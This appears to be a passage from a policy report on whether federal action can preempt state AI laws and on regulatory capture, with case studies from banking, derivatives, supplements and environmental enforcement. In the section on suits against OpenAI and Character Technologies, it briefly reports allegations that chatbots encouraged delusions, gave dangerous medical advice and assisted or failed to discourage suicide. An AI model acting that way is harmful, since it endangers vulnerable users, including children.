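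*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) shows that whether a federal rule displaces state law can depend on the agency's reasons for the rule. Another federal rule let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for certain rear seats. Thanh Williamson died in a seat with only a lap belt, and her family sued. The Court allowed the claim without dissent because the department had left the choice open mainly out of doubt that shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost. If such a cost judgment were enough to displace state law, nearly every federal minimum standard would become a maximum.

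The hospital's negligence claim against Arden, the fictional developer whose untested update miscalculated drug doses, would depend on the same question. If the Testing Bureau had excused modest updates because testing them cost too much, a jury could still decide that a careful developer would have tested. Arden would have a better defense if the Bureau had explained in its rule that it was leaving developers free to try different safety methods in order to learn which worked.

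### When an agency gives up its authority

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strong ones in 2015, after classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, the category over which it has its broadest powers. Under new leadership, it repealed the rules and the classification in an order published in January 2018. The order also barred states from adopting similar rules.

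In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but struck down its bar on state rules. The court held that the FCC could not stop states from regulating broadband providers in this way because it had given up its own authority to do so when it reclassified broadband. One judge dissented, fearing that states could undo a national policy of deregulation. The majority replied that providers could still challenge particular state laws that conflicted with federal policy.

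California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and the Justice Department sued to block it the day the governor signed it. The department dropped its suit in February 2021, after the presidency changed hands, but trade groups for internet providers continued theirs. They argued that the state law obstructed the FCC's choice of light regulation. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) because the FCC had decided that it lacked the power to impose net neutrality rules, rather than choosing not to use that power.

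Congress is better placed than an agency to keep a field unregulated. When it ended federal control over air fares in 1978, it also prohibited states from regulating airline prices, routes and services. The FCC's statutory forbearance authority restricts states much less. When the FCC sets aside a provision of the communications statute, state regulators may not enforce that provision either, but the forbearance clause does not mention the states' own laws.

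### The December 2025 order after a year

President Trump's order of December 2025 told several federal agencies to act against state AI laws. Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that month in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order itself displaced no state law, and doubted that the agencies had much legal authority to act.

The Justice Department announced its litigation task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. It is separate from the task force the department formed in November to coordinate its own criminal and civil AI cases (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Attorney General Bondi's memo listed unlawful interference with interstate commerce first among the grounds for challenging state laws. The Constitution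 gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden it, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause.

Bullock considered the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Court was mainly concerned with laws that favor local businesses, and state AI laws generally don't. Critics of those laws prefer a 1970 precedent that lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. That case concerned an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack cantaloupes in the state, which the Court noted was not a safety law. Bullock also expected few successful preemption claims, since there were hardly any federal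 AI regulations to displace state law.

The department's first case under the order relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than either of these arguments. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI in areas such as lending and hiring to guard against discriminatory results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while excusing discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument does not depend on federal restraint, and it would apply equally to a federal statute with the same terms.

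No court ruled on it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the parties asked to pause the case, and that on April 27 a magistrate judge shielded companies from investigation and penalties for violations occurring up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request to block the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14. The suit probably added pressure, but Polis had signed the original with public reservations and legislators had already postponed it once. In July the FTC raised similar objections to the replacement.

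Minnesota bans AI tools that add realistic intimate body parts to a picture of a person, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department supported xAI without joining the suit. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the department's brief, in which it cited the December order and objected that the state's definition, unlike the federal one, would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. But a stricter state definition does not by itself conflict with federal law, because a company can comply with both laws by following the stricter one.

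According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused on September 4 to block the Minnesota ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue, and did not discuss whether xAI's arguments were likely to succeed. xAI appealed. In March it had also failed to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it has appealed that decision too. *xAI v. Bonta*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists only constitutional claims in the California case. None of the three cases produced a ruling that federal policy displaces a state AI law.

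### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC was due to explain by March 11 how the federal ban on deception displaces some state AI laws. It missed the deadline, as Axios reported in April, and voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to publish a proposal for comment. The FTC (2026) reasons that users expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and their own goals, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers answers toward some other goal. By this reasoning, a state law that forces companies to steer answers would require deception, and the federal ban would displace it.

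The argument has a gap, because the proposal accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly what its model aims for. A company could therefore adjust its model as a state requires, disclose this prominently, and obey both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that state pressure makes hidden steering more likely and that full disclosure is hard in practice. No court has tested this argument.

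The Supreme Court has been wary of agencies that simply announce preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's maker over its warnings. The FDA had approved the label and stated in the introduction to a rule that such claims interfered with its work. The Court gave that statement no weight, partly because the agency had not asked states for their views and had reversed its earlier position. The FTC did ask for comments on its policy statement, which helps, but the statement is only guidance. In its comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws when Congress has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in late November.

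Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would have little effect on the frontier acts in California and New York, which require disclosure but do not require developers to change a model's answers.

The FCC's part of the order would affect those acts more directly, because the FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones. It did not have to start until 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list of onerous state laws, and Commerce missed its March deadline for that list. FCC Chair Brendan Carr told a congressional hearing that he would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

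State officials had objected even earlier, when the FCC raised state AI laws in an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. On December 17, 2025, attorneys general from 22 states of both parties and the District of Columbia argued that the FCC had no power to displace these laws. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* quotes their view that none is "remotely related" to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks. *Mozilla* supports them. Since the FCC could not stop states from regulating broadband providers after giving up its own authority, it would struggle to displace state rules for AI models, which Congress never gave it authority to regulate. It could require AI companies to disclose information only if a statute allowed it, and nobody has identified an obvious one.

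Threats to withhold federal money have been more effective than legal argument. Bullock thought the order's threat to states' shares of a $42.45 billion broadband program was the part most likely to influence them, especially small conservative states that need the money more than California or New York do. Louisiana's AI bills stalled after the White House threatened the state's broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. No federal law had displaced the bills, and officials had not yet defined "onerous". Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that, as of September 30, states were still waiting for guidance on how they could use the broadband money.

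### Why Congress has not displaced state AI laws

Congress can block state AI laws, a power the agencies lack. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Budget bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their provisions must concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to the federal broadband program. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, objected that this forced states to choose between expanding broadband and protecting consumers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025).

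On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost. He had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, but she withdrew her support. She did not want Congress to block state protections, particularly for children, before it had passed its own, and her objection explains the defeat better than the vote count does. The revised ban had an exception for child safety, but senators disagreed about whether it was strong enough. The ban would also have stopped Republican states from enforcing their own laws and offered them no federal protections in return.

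Supporters next tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but lawmakers left it out, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Trump signed the December order soon afterward. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating with Congress to limit state AI laws in return for child safety legislation, but they had not agreed on a text. The current House bill would replace only some state duties on developers with federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them even less likely.

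### Suits over harm that has already happened

States can sue AI companies without an AI statute. Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, similar to the federal one the FTC enforces, and the FTC's decision to bring or drop a case does not bind state officials.

A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, the day *Federal AI Preemption Talks* appeared. Florida sued the company that month, and eight more state attorneys general sued it on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants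 to work with states on rules for the whole industry. California filed a separate suit in November over the break-in at Hugging Face, extending this approach to a security incident.

OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged injuries. An early ruling against another company suggests that such claims can survive an initial challenge. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, proceed over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

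A company in such a case cannot use Honda's defense, because no federal standard for chatbots or frontier models gives it a protected choice. The September 2026 accord and the voluntary review of new models do not provide that defense either, because a voluntary program imposes no federal requirement that state law could obstruct. A developer could still show a jury that it took part in the review, as evidence of care.

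Private plaintiffs can sue under some federal statutes even when federal agencies hold back. About a week before the accord, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust law lets private plaintiffs sue for three times their losses. Justice Department guidance approving cooperation on safety would therefore not prevent such a suit, although a statutory safe harbor could.

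Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing before release. A plaintiff usually has to wait for harm, then prove what caused it, and a company may not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Consumer suits also concentrate on products that many people use, which leaves out models that a developer runs only internally.

### One national rule or fifty

The White House argues that differing state rules raise costs and that, in Trump's words, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules" (quoted by Morrison Foerster, 2025). Bondi's memo adds that fifty regimes are hardest on start-ups. The argument has some merit. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global, and a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If Colorado requires different answers about loans, Texans may get them too, though they never voted for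 Colorado's legislators.

The states reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes them as filling a vacuum, and legislators introduced AI bills in all fifty states in 2025. State laws can also show Congress what works before it legislates for the whole country. The bipartisan letter to the FCC suggests that the states' position has support in both parties, and Republican-led Florida was the first of these states to sue OpenAI.

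For frontier AI, the burden of differing state rules looks modest. Few companies have duties under the California and New York acts, and most start-ups fall below the thresholds. Once New York's act takes effect, a developer may have to report the same incident to both states, with different deadlines, but it can prepare one account and send it to both. The argument for uniformity is stronger for laws that change how a model behaves, such as Colorado's original act.

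Federal restraint is a poor way to get uniformity in either case. An agency has the best chance of displacing state law when it has authority over a subject and uses that authority, as the Transportation Department did with airbags. A president who wants one national rule for frontier models needs Congress to write it, or at least to bar states from writing their own.

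## Which approach is easier for industry to capture?

An industry can usually win over a regulator more easily than a legislature, but what it wins from a legislature lasts longer. A company seeking lenient enforcement has to persuade a few officials, often in private, and may later have to persuade their successors. A company seeking a statutory exemption has to persuade a majority of legislators, more or less in public, but only once. The history of American banking, derivatives and dietary supplements mostly fits this pattern. The main complication is that legislators often press regulators to be lenient.

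### Capture and ordinary influence

Economists once explained regulation as a way to correct market failures and protect poorly informed consumers. *Obstacles to Optimal Policy*, a study of banking reform, calls this the public interest approach. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them benefits the market won't, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. A small industry with a lot at stake can organize to get these benefits, while the cost is spread across millions of consumers who each lose too little to notice. Capture, which steers regulation toward the industry's interests and away from the public's, can therefore produce more regulation as well as less.

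Stigler's theory makes it easy to see capture everywhere. Lobbying is legal and often useful, since companies know things about their products that officials don't. In a 2014 book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did something that plausibly caused it. It isn't enough that a rule pleases companies. Carpenter and Moss also treated capture as a matter of degree, so a weakly captured agency may still do more good than harm.

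Quiet capture is hard to observe because agencies often don't have to publish the relief they grant, and courts seldom review decisions not to enforce. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases that ended in disaster and from an unusual arrangement in which two sets of regulators took turns applying the same rules to the same banks.

### Insolvent thrifts in the 1980s

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used deposits to make long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates surged between 1979 and 1981, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money in 1981. The fund that insured their deposits had about $6 billion, and dealing with all the insolvent thrifts would have cost more than $25 billion.

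The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, let most of them stay open. Between 1980 and 1982 it cut their minimum capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, from 5% to 3%. It also allowed accounting methods that made thrifts look healthier than they were, according to *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (Kane and Yu, 1994). Even with the lower minimum, 445 thrifts that fell below it received forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986, according to *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The number of insolvent thrifts rose from 112 in 1981 to 705 in 1985, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*.

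The owners of an insolvent thrift have a reason to gamble if it stays open. Suppose the thrift owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the regulator closes it now, the insurer pays the missing $5 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners could put $20 million of its assets into a property development that has a one-in-four chance of returning $40 million and otherwise returns nothing. On average the project loses half the money. But if it succeeds, the owners have a thrift worth $15 million, and if it fails, they are no worse off. The insurer's expected bill rises from $5 million to almost $19 million. Romer and Weingast call this "gambling for resurrection" and think it largely explains why the losses grew so fast. Congress had made such gambling easier in 1982 by widening the range of assets thrifts could hold.

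The Congressional Budget Office estimated that forbearance toward insolvent thrifts cost $66 billion in 1990 dollars. It looked at 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or merged since 1980 or expected to deal with in 1991. On average, they had been insolvent for 38 months by then. The total bill was $127 billion, against an estimated $61 billion if the government had stepped in as soon as each thrift became insolvent (American Banker's *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter defending the estimate).

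The CBO counted thrifts that failed, but according to the same letter, allowing for the spared thrifts that recovered lowered its estimate by only $1.5 billion. Kane and Yu describe a 1992 study that followed 952 thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979, including those that later recovered, and put the cost of delay at $6 billion to $12 billion. Another study from that year concluded that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers in the late 1980s, because many troubled thrifts chose not to take excessive risks. Kane and Yu reanalyzed the same data and found that the cost of delay kept rising, on average, between 1985 and 1989. Most of these studies find a loss, but its size is uncertain because they cover different thrifts and years.

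The damage also reached beyond the insurance fund. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, compared states by how much forbearance they received. Regulators might have gone easiest on states already heading for trouble, so he used a historical difference between states to separate cause from effect. Some states had chartered savings banks since the 1800s. These banks had a different federal insurer with far more money and staff, so their states tended to get less forbearance. States with more forbearance had a property boom in the 1980s and then a bigger bust, with a cumulative loss of more than 3% of real output.

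The thrifts' owners gained from all this, and many had lobbied for it. But Romer and Weingast conclude that Congress was the main source of the forbearance in the crucial years from 1985 to 1987. In late 1985 the Bank Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, told Congress that the insurance fund needed another $14 billion to $15 billion. Congress took nearly two years to act and then provided $10.8 billion, by which time the estimated problem had grown to $50 billion. Without enough money to pay depositors, regulators could not close many thrifts. When they tried to be stricter, members of Congress intervened. In the best-known case, five senators met with regulators in 1987 about Lincoln Savings, which failed two years later. Its owner, Charles Keating, had given heavily to the senators' campaigns and causes.

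Romer and Weingast regard most of this as "fairly routine politics", the same kind of help members of Congress give a voter with a lost Social Security check. Kane and Yu add that top officials had a motive unrelated to the industry, because delay spared them from admitting how much the fund had lost. Discretion made the forbearance possible, but the thrifts got much of it by going to Congress.

### The capital triggers of 1991

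Congress responded by taking away some of bank regulators' discretion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) had found that in about half of 72 banks struggling to meet capital standards, regulators had neither restored the capital nor fixed the underlying problem. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally. A statute passed later that year sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires increasingly severe action as a bank drops through them. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or appoint someone to take it over.

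These triggers had no serious test until 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures since then, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the trigger process and then failed cost the fund money, and as a share of assets those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that never went through it. The triggers worked poorly because they were based on capital, which tends to fall late, after bad loans and bad management have done damage. Until capital falls, regulators keep their discretion. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

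Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, though both had strong capital measures the year before, according to GAO. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had been raising concerns about the banks since as early as 2018 but did not bring enforcement actions, and it estimated that the failures may cost the Deposit Insurance Fund $22.5 billion. GAO wants Congress to add triggers for regulatory action based on earlier warning signs, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. As of February 2026, Congress had not done so.

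Mandatory triggers may still help against capture. A senator will find it hard to talk a regulator out of a duty to act when a bank's capital falls to 2%, and GAO did not estimate what losses would have been without triggers. But regulators keep their discretion until a trigger applies, and someone has to define what it measures. In the early 1980s, the Bank Board weakened a capital requirement by changing the accounting rules, without formally waiving the requirement.

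### Two sets of examiners, one set of rules

The best evidence on everyday discretion comes from bank examinations. Under a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. Both rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (extreme concern). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation as a natural experiment, comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule determines who comes next, a federal examiner is no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

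Federal examiners issued 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Among downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, partly offsetting the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for a bank's management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgment. Under federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. In states where the gap was larger, more banks failed and fewer repaid the federal rescue money they had received after 2008.

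The researchers found no support for the suspicion that state examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them. Examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments were short of money and trained staff. That does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because nothing suggests that banks caused the leniency. A state official who avoids a downgrade for fear of job losses may be mistaken, but he is acting on a view of the public interest.

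A 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* said that capture by the industry could explain some of the gap between states. The association of state bank supervisors sent comments on the draft that March (CSBS 2012). The published version, from 2014, instead attributes the gap to local economic conditions and, to some extent, resources. Better tests may well explain the change. If researchers with 15 years of confidential ratings had trouble telling capture from sympathy, outsiders who see only an agency's public decisions will have more trouble.

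The experiment also leaves out that banks can sometimes take advantage of discretion without influencing anyone, by switching to a regulator they prefer. Agarwal and colleagues cite Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that became a thrift in 2007 after its previous regulators began to look harder at its property appraisals and riskier loans. Its new regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, also oversaw Washington Mutual, whose failure in 2008 was the largest of any bank in American history.

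### The derivatives exclusion of 2000

Derivatives allow a comparison of the two approaches because a federal agency exempted them by rule before Congress did so by statute. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Banks arrange many of them, known as swaps, privately with their customers. Federal law required futures, a related kind of contract, to trade on regulated exchanges, and it was unclear whether swaps counted as futures. The CFTC, the derivatives regulator, issued a policy statement in 1989 and then, with new authority from Congress, an exemption in 1993 (CFTC 2000).

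The exemption covered only customized swaps, but by the mid-1990s dealers were using standard contracts, according to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a critical account by a consumer advocacy group. Swaps based on share prices did not qualify, which left their legal status in doubt, according to GAO's *Commodity Exchange Act Issues Remain*. The agency could also change its policy, and in 1998 it seemed about to when, under its chair, Brooksley Born, it announced that it was "reexamining its approach" to the market (CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*). The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly objected. Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps, and Born left in 1999.

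That November a working group of the same agencies, now including the CFTC, unanimously called for legislation to give the market more legal certainty, according to a CFTC chronology. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. In a report for Congress, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, Jickling (2003) called it the most significant change to the underlying statute in 25 years. The act removed most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority and stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them. Congress put it inside a huge year-end spending package, which weakens the claim that the public can watch statutes more easily than agency decisions.

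In 2008 AIG, an insurer that had sold swaps promising to cover losses on mortgage securities, could not pay what it owed on them. The federal government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout 2011) argues that the 2000 act was the main cause of the crisis because it removed centuries-old legal limits on speculation. That is probably too strong. In 2010 Gary Gensler, then chair of the CFTC, told the commission investigating the crisis that derivatives had played "a central role" but that there were many causes (CFTC). Swaps had also been lightly regulated before 2000, under the agency's own exemption.

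The act did make the policy harder to correct. Under the 1993 exemption, a worried CFTC chair could start a rulemaking, as Born apparently meant to. After 2000, changing the policy required a new statute, which Congress passed only after a financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 repealed the exclusion after nine and a half years and required dealers to report all their swaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* explains that secrecy had deepened the panic because nobody knew how much the banks stood to lose.

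The case for calling this capture is fairly good but incomplete. Dealers lobbied for the exclusion, and it left the public exposed. But the country's leading financial regulators also recommended it, and they seem to have believed in it. The CFTC's power to correct itself did not help much in 1998, when Congress stepped in as soon as the agency tried to use it.

### Dietary supplements and ephedra

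A drug maker must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 spares the makers of vitamins, herbs and similar products that duty. If the FDA wants to remove a supplement from sale, the government has to prove that it is unsafe. Manufacturers campaigned hard for the act, and one of its chief sponsors, Senator Orrin Hatch, represented Utah, where many of them are based. Customers who feared losing their vitamins also wrote to Congress in very large numbers in support of it.

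Ephedra, an herbal stimulant sold for weight loss, was the hardest test of this arrangement. After reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, the FDA proposed a limit on doses in 1997. GAO questioned the evidence for the limit, and the FDA withdrew the proposal in 2000. Companies had no duty to pass on the complaints they received, and Metabolife, a leading seller, had thousands that it had not reported. In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a professional baseball pitcher, died after taking ephedra. The FDA issued a ban a year later, more than nine years after the act and nearly seven after its first proposal. A trial judge in Utah struck down part of the ban in 2005, and an appeals court restored it in 2006.

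Some of that delay was the FDA's own fault, since its first proposal rested on weak evidence. But if ephedra had been regulated as a drug, its manufacturers would have had to supply the evidence before they could sell it. Congress amended the law in 2006 to make companies report serious harm, but it has left the burden of proof on the FDA. In 2019 the FDA's commissioner said that the market had grown from about 4,000 products in 1994 to more than 50,000. The makers of those products all have a reason to defend the act, which helps explain why it has lasted 32 years, compared with about seven for forbearance toward insolvent thrifts.

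### AI companies and the rules for them

Changes to the June 2026 order on voluntary review of new models fit the pattern of quiet influence over officials. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump was due to sign a first version on May 21. It was already mild, with no penalties or licensing. Hours before the ceremony, David Sacks, his former AI adviser, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by phone, and Trump called off the signing. The order he signed twelve days later gave the government up to 30 days of early access instead of 90. Nobody had to hold a vote, take public comments or publish the objections to make these changes.

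Whether this was capture depends on what the public interest required, which is the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that AI makes hardest to apply. Nobody can yet show that another 60 days of access would have made the public safer, and Trump explained the delay by pointing to competition with China. The same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after he signed. Officials controlled by the industry probably would not have done that, though officials who favor some companies over others might have. With or without capture, discretion gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

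Governments also have their own reasons to regulate leniently. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that a government regulates companies it also depends on for its own operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes. This motive is closer to the state bank examiners' worry about local jobs than to bribery.

California's legislature was not much more open than the White House. SB 53 was strongest in July 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press. A committee that decides in secret which bills survive weakened it on August 29, and more changes followed on September 5, eight days before the final vote. Lawmakers dropped the requirement for outside audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed the duty to report tampering with or theft of a model's weights to cases where somebody dies or is hurt. The office of the bill's author,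 Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When reporters asked who had wanted which edits, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

The public record does not show which changes the companies obtained. At least one change went against them, when the legislature lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. But because the result is a statute, only the legislature can correct the narrow duty to report stolen weights if it was a mistake.

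Companies are also spending to influence who gets elected to legislatures, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It soon announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta launched its own super PAC to resist regulation. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Spending on both sides makes one-sided capture less likely than it was with the thrifts, when hardly anyone lobbied to close them, but there may still be no one spending to represent the public.

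### Do safety rules favor incumbents?

Some critics say instead that leading developers promote safety rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The idea is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business.

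The charge that incumbents use regulation to protect themselves from competitors fits SB 53 poorly, because the act's revenue threshold spares start-ups from its heaviest duties. San Francisco Public Press counted five companies subject to the act when it passed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies also did not act like a group seeking protection. Only Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as compliant. Anthropic could still gain an edge over rivals that have spent less on safety, though it may also sincerely want the rules.

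Sacks's argument would be much stronger against a license that every developer needed before releasing a model. It also has some force against the September 2026 accord, because only six large companies agreed to develop its safety standards. If Congress eventually made those standards binding on every developer, those companies would have written the rules for their future competitors.

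## What happens to compliance when enforcement is relaxed or a safe harbor is offered?

Companies tend to comply less when regulators stop checking on them. When the law offers a safe harbor, many companies meet its conditions, though that does not always reduce the harm the law was meant to prevent. Studies can measure how often companies break the law, how well they test and report, or how much new business they start because they feel safer from legal trouble. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a factory that stops testing its smoke will report fewer violations even if it pollutes more.

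### The EPA's pandemic policy

On March 20, 2020, the oil industry's main trade group asked President Trump for leniency on "non-essential" duties such as routine testing and reporting, according to Nost, Breseman and colleagues in *More Permission to Pollute*. Six days later, Susan Bodine, who ran enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), announced a nonenforcement policy in the memo *COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020). Under the policy, the agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, sampling, training or reporting if it agreed that the pandemic had caused the lapse.

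The policy was more lenient about paperwork than about pollution. In a letter to New York's attorney general in May 2020, EPA (2020) explained that companies had to make every effort to comply, and that it would decide case by case whether to excuse a plant whose lapses had caused harm. It offered no leniency for intentional violations. But companies could cut back on routine monitoring without prior approval, and the agency had more than 1.1 million facilities to oversee.

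Monitoring and reporting did decline during the EPA's temporary suspension of enforcement in 2020. Nost and colleagues, part of a network of researchers who track federal environmental data, compared the EPA's records for March and April 2020 with those for earlier years. Companies ran about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a 40% drop. Reported violations of water pollution permits fell by 20%, from about 25,000 to 20,000. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of cleaner water, because so many facilities had stopped reporting. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022), a small analysis by an environmental group, also found a drop in pollution reports.

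Only 325 facilities told the EPA that the pandemic had kept them from filing their water reports, which Bodine took as a sign that industry was hardly using the policy. But 16,550 filed late or not at all, which Nost and colleagues took as a sign that companies were using it without saying so. Neither number settles how widely companies used the policy, because thousands of facilities miss these deadlines every year. The count of missing reports was the fourth highest in two decades and higher than in two of the previous three springs.

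Whether pollution itself rose is harder to establish. Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared counties that had six or more industrial sites on the EPA's list of toxic releases with counties that had fewer. They used daily readings of fine particles, which can lodge deep in the lungs, from February 24 to April 25, 2020. After the policy began, pollution in the industrial counties was about 12% (0.82 micrograms per cubic meter) higher relative to the others. A revised version published in a journal in 2021 has nearly the same figure.

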